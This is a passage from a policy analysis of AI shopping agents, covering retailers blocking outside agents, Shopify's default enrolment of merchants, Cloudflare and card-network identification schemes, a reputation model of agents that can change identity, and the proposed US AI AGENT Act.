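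Amazon might well reach that figure, because many of its customers have Prime memberships and shop there out of habit. A small shoe shop probably would not, because an agent it refuses can buy similar shoes elsewhere in seconds. Amazon has another reason to refuse outside agents, because it has its own, such as Buy for Me, and some people who cannot use Muse on Amazon may use that instead. An outside operator gains nothing from labelling its agent under these conditions.

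Market dominance can't be the only reason retailers refuse agents. The Paypers' *Shopify lets AI agents complete checkout via WebMCP* mentions reports that Adidas, which is far less dominant in online retail than Amazon, has also moved to stop agents from buying on its site.

### A platform that decides for its merchants

Shopify runs the software behind other companies' shops and benefits when those shops sell more, whichever agent brings the customer. On 28 September, it opened its checkout to agents working inside a shopper's browser, before it turned on the Personal Agent Protocol for all its merchants. McSaveney (2026), in *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on*, reports that merchants didn't have to do anything and that Shopify's documentation does not describe a way to turn the feature off.

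An agent can use these checkout tools to inspect an order, change the delivery address and, once the shopper agrees, place the order. The Paypers reports that Shopify wants developers to use the tools instead of having agents work through pages designed for people. This gives operators an incentive that blocking cannot, because a purpose-built checkout should fail less often and so make each visit worth more. Using the tools presumably reveals that the visitor is software, but not necessarily who operates it.

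Shopify can move this quickly because its merchants have left many such decisions to it. Search Engine Journal's *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel* describes a setting called "Allow Shopify to manage for me", which is on unless the merchant turns it off. The setting enrols eligible shops in each new AI sales channel that Shopify adds, and it let Shopify share their products with Meta on the day Muse launched. One channel is for start-ups building experimental shopping agents, so the default benefits newcomers as well as Meta. Merchants can opt out of individual channels.

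The default may also have drawbacks that merchants don't notice. When a customer pays inside Meta's or Google's app, the tracking code on the merchant's site doesn't run, so a merchant who relies on that code won't see the sale in her statistics. The number of enrolled shops therefore measures the reach of Shopify's decisions rather than how many merchants considered agents and wanted them.

### Traffic filters and card networks

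A filtering company can pressure operators that few sites could risk confronting alone. According to Lee and Becker, Cloudflare planned from 15 September to extend its customers' blocks on AI training to crawlers that combine training with search, including Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's. A single site that blocked Google's crawler might disappear from Google's results while its competitors stayed. If many sites block it at once, Google has a reason to run separate crawlers for training and search. The same pressure could make an operator use separate identifiers for its shopping agents and its training crawlers.

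Cloudflare's paying customers are mostly sites, so its defaults will tend to favour them over agents' users. Card networks need both shoppers and shops, which gives them more reason to find terms that suit both sides. They also control a means of payment that most shopping agents need. techAU's *Shopify Digital Stores are now ready for customers’ agents to go shopping* reports that when an agent uses Shop Pay, Shopify's payment service, at a shop outside Shopify, the service pays with tokens from Mastercard, Visa or Discover and never gives the agent the card itself.

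If a network issued such tokens only to identified agents, an unlabelled agent that depended on them could not buy anything. In the model, *d* would approach 100% for purchases. This rule would not affect an agent that uses a card saved in the customer's browser, because the shop would see an ordinary payment. Card networks also have no influence over agents that only read, post or like things, so their schemes can do little for the forum reader.

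### Rival standards and companies that join several

Many companies have joined several standards rather than choosing one. The Paypers' *Shopify launches agentic storefronts for AI channels* lists Walmart, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard among the supporters of the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Shopify and Google developed so that agents can find and buy products. Walmart, Stripe and Visa later joined the Personal Agent Protocol, although Visa already had its own protocol.

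Large companies can join several competing standards efforts with little commitment. Joining lets them influence each draft and ensures they aren't left out if one standard wins. A partner list is therefore weak evidence that a standard will succeed, particularly when the same companies appear on its rivals' lists.

Some of these standards also do different jobs. In one purchase, an agent could use the Universal Commerce Protocol to search and check out, the Personal Agent Protocol to access the customer's account, and Web Bot Auth to sign its requests.

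When standards compete, small operators suffer most. Suppose three incompatible labelling schemes each cover a third of an operator's visits, and supporting each one costs $5,000 a year. Each scheme pays for itself only if the operator makes at least 5 million visits a year, three times the break-even point for a single shared scheme. The difference would hardly matter to Meta, but a small developer would probably support only the scheme that its largest source of customers uses, or none.

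Common components make it easier to support several schemes. Visa's and Mastercard's schemes share a foundation with Web Bot Auth, so an operator that signs requests for one can reuse much of the work for the others. Shopify similarly uses the Universal Commerce Protocol both for agents in a shopper's browser and for those that connect from their own servers, according to The Paypers. Merchants can support both kinds of agent without maintaining the integrations themselves, but they depend more on Shopify.

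### Reputation when an agent can change its identity

In principle, a small operator could earn trust by behaving well under the same label for long enough. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies when the fear of losing a reputation keeps an agent honest if a new identity is easy to get. In each period of the paper's mathematical model, an agent either provides its service honestly for a fee or takes part of the money customers have entrusted to it and starts again with a poor record. A better and longer record brings in more business, which gives the agent more to lose by cheating but also more to steal.

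The simplest version assumes that reputations change very slowly and that agents pay no deposit. Suppose an agent can steal a share *θ* of the money entrusted to it, charges a share *f* as its fee, and discounts income one period later by a factor *β*. For each dollar of business per period, serving honestly forever is worth *f*/(1 − *β*). If *θ* is larger than this, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting.

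In the numerical examples by Gatta and colleagues, the amount an agent could steal (*θ*) is 0.7 and the fee (*f*) is 0.06. If the agent is patient, with a *β* of 0.95, its future fees are worth 1.2, which is more than it could steal, so its reason to stay honest strengthens as its reputation grows. If *β* is 0.9, the fees are worth only 0.6, and the temptation to cheat grows with the agent's reputation.

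A deposit that the agent loses if it cheats can reverse this. Suppose the impatient agent must deposit 30% of the money it handles, and tying up that deposit costs it 3% per period. Cheating then brings in only 0.4, while the future fees, after the cost of the deposit, are worth 0.51. But honest agents must also pay that cost, and in the model a larger deposit gives them less reason to invest in service quality. Deposits would probably be hardest on small developers, who pay more to borrow.

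Web Bot Auth ties an operator's reputation to a web domain, and a new domain usually costs only a few dollars a year. A start-up could easily abandon its domain after a fraud, but OpenAI would suffer enormous losses if it abandoned chatgpt.com. A site therefore has reason to trust OpenAI's signature more than an unknown developer's, even if both are equally honest, and this favours companies that are already large.

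The model has not been tested against data from real markets, and it fits shopping agents imperfectly. In the model, the party who decides to cheat is also the one whose reputation is at stake. But when one user of a popular agent commits fraud, the operator's reputation suffers and the user may lose nothing.

### The objection that list-keepers decide who may enter

If sites trust only agents on a list, whoever keeps the list can decide which agents do business with them. The list-keeper may be slow, make mistakes or have a competing product. Even a fair one may set requirements that only established companies can meet.

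In the model, pressure to label can harm small developers even if nobody intends to be unfair. For example, a small developer's agent might make 100,000 visits a year, worth $2,000 if all succeed. With the starting figures, labelling would cost $5,000 and prevent $300 in losses, so the developer goes without a label and earns $1,500 from the visits that get through. If filters become strict enough to refuse 90% of unlabelled agents, the developer's income without a label falls to $200. Labelling would then prevent $1,600 in losses, which is still far less than it costs. A large operator under the same pressure labels its agent and continues operating.

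Lee and Becker acknowledge a related problem with crawlers. Many sites can't realistically refuse a large search company that uses one crawler for both search and training, and newcomers without that advantage may resort to evasion to catch up. A list that honest newcomers cannot join would give agent developers the same motive for evasion.

Open registries, such as those that Guerreiro and colleagues propose, let developers get listed without a gatekeeper's permission, but sites don't have to check them. Most site owners will probably keep their filtering company's default settings, so joining even several little-used registries may not help a developer.

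Several competing lists would help more if sites had to respect each of them. A bill in the US Senate takes a step in this direction. Its June discussion draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, recognise several independent bodies to certify agents. No single agent provider or large platform could own a certifier or provide most of its income. But a certifier funded jointly by several large companies would still qualify, so established companies could keep considerable influence over the requirements.

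A site can also set its own rules, which any agent can follow without joining a list. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file called `agent-permissions.json`, modelled on robots.txt. In one example, a site lets agents press its "Post" button at most ten times an hour and requires them to add "_bot" to their usernames, which would give human readers a visible label.

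The file is easy to write and requires no central platform, but like robots.txt, it cannot force agents to comply. Marro and colleagues expect sites to focus on blocking agents that break the rules, which still requires detecting them. They also acknowledge that sites funded by advertising may not want to admit agents on any terms. The proposal therefore helps small developers most on sites that are willing to serve agents but have had no convenient way to set conditions.

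### Duties on platforms and agents that users control

Kapoor and colleagues would address the imbalance by supporting "agent advocates", their term for agents that act only for their users and run on the user's own hardware or in a private cloud. They want public funding for capable open models and computing power, so that small companies can build such agents without depending on a platform. They also want competition regulators to stop platforms from blocking these agents. In return, each agent would carry credentials that describe its abilities and link its actions, probably under a pseudonym, to a person or company that can be held responsible for them.

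Pattison and colleagues likewise propose duties for both agents and platforms. Agents would identify themselves, and platforms would have to disclose which agents they block or slow down, and why. Platforms could restrict agents to prevent fraud or server overload, but not to protect their own agents from competition.

Labelling would be less risky for operators if platforms disclosed when they refuse agents. At present an operator may not be able to tell whether its agent failed because of a bug, a filter or a deliberate refusal, so it can't easily work out whether a label helps. Disclosure would also let customers avoid shops that refuse their agents, though this works best where they have a choice of shops. Amazon told everyone who sent Muse to its site that it was refusing the agent, but many of them had reasons to shop there anyway.

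Existing US law imposes few such duties. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court affirmed that a company generally has no duty to help its competitors. Pattison and his co-authors see more promise in consumer protection law, under which the FTC might act against a service that sells subscriptions while secretly degrading its customers' agents. They think a general right of access for agents would need new legislation.

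The AI AGENT Act would require covered platforms to let registered agents do what their users may do, through an interface separate from the ordinary site. Senator Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The discussion draft applied to platforms with more than 50 million US customers. Under that draft, a platform could turn away an unregistered agent or one that repeatedly facilitated fraud. If it refused an agent on security grounds, it would have to explain why to the agent's provider and the FTC, and the provider could appeal.

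In the model, the draft would reduce *b* on the largest platforms and keep *d* high for agents that don't register. Agents would get access in exchange for identifying themselves, a trade Amazon never offered Perplexity. Registration would add to *F*, but the FTC could accept a provider's own declaration, which might keep the increase small. A person who runs her own agent also counts as a provider under the draft, so she would have to register.

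Regulators have opened dominant networks to outsiders before. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, cites the 1968 Carterfone decision, in which US regulators made telephone companies let customers connect their own devices. She also warns that the European Union has struggled to enforce similar duties against Apple and Meta. A platform can usually find a security reason for a restriction, and a regulator needs technical expertise and time to show that the reason is a pretext.

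Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and deal with a platform as if they were the user. Comet and some copies of OpenClaw work this way. If the new interface were slow, expensive or limited, their users could keep using the ordinary site without a label.
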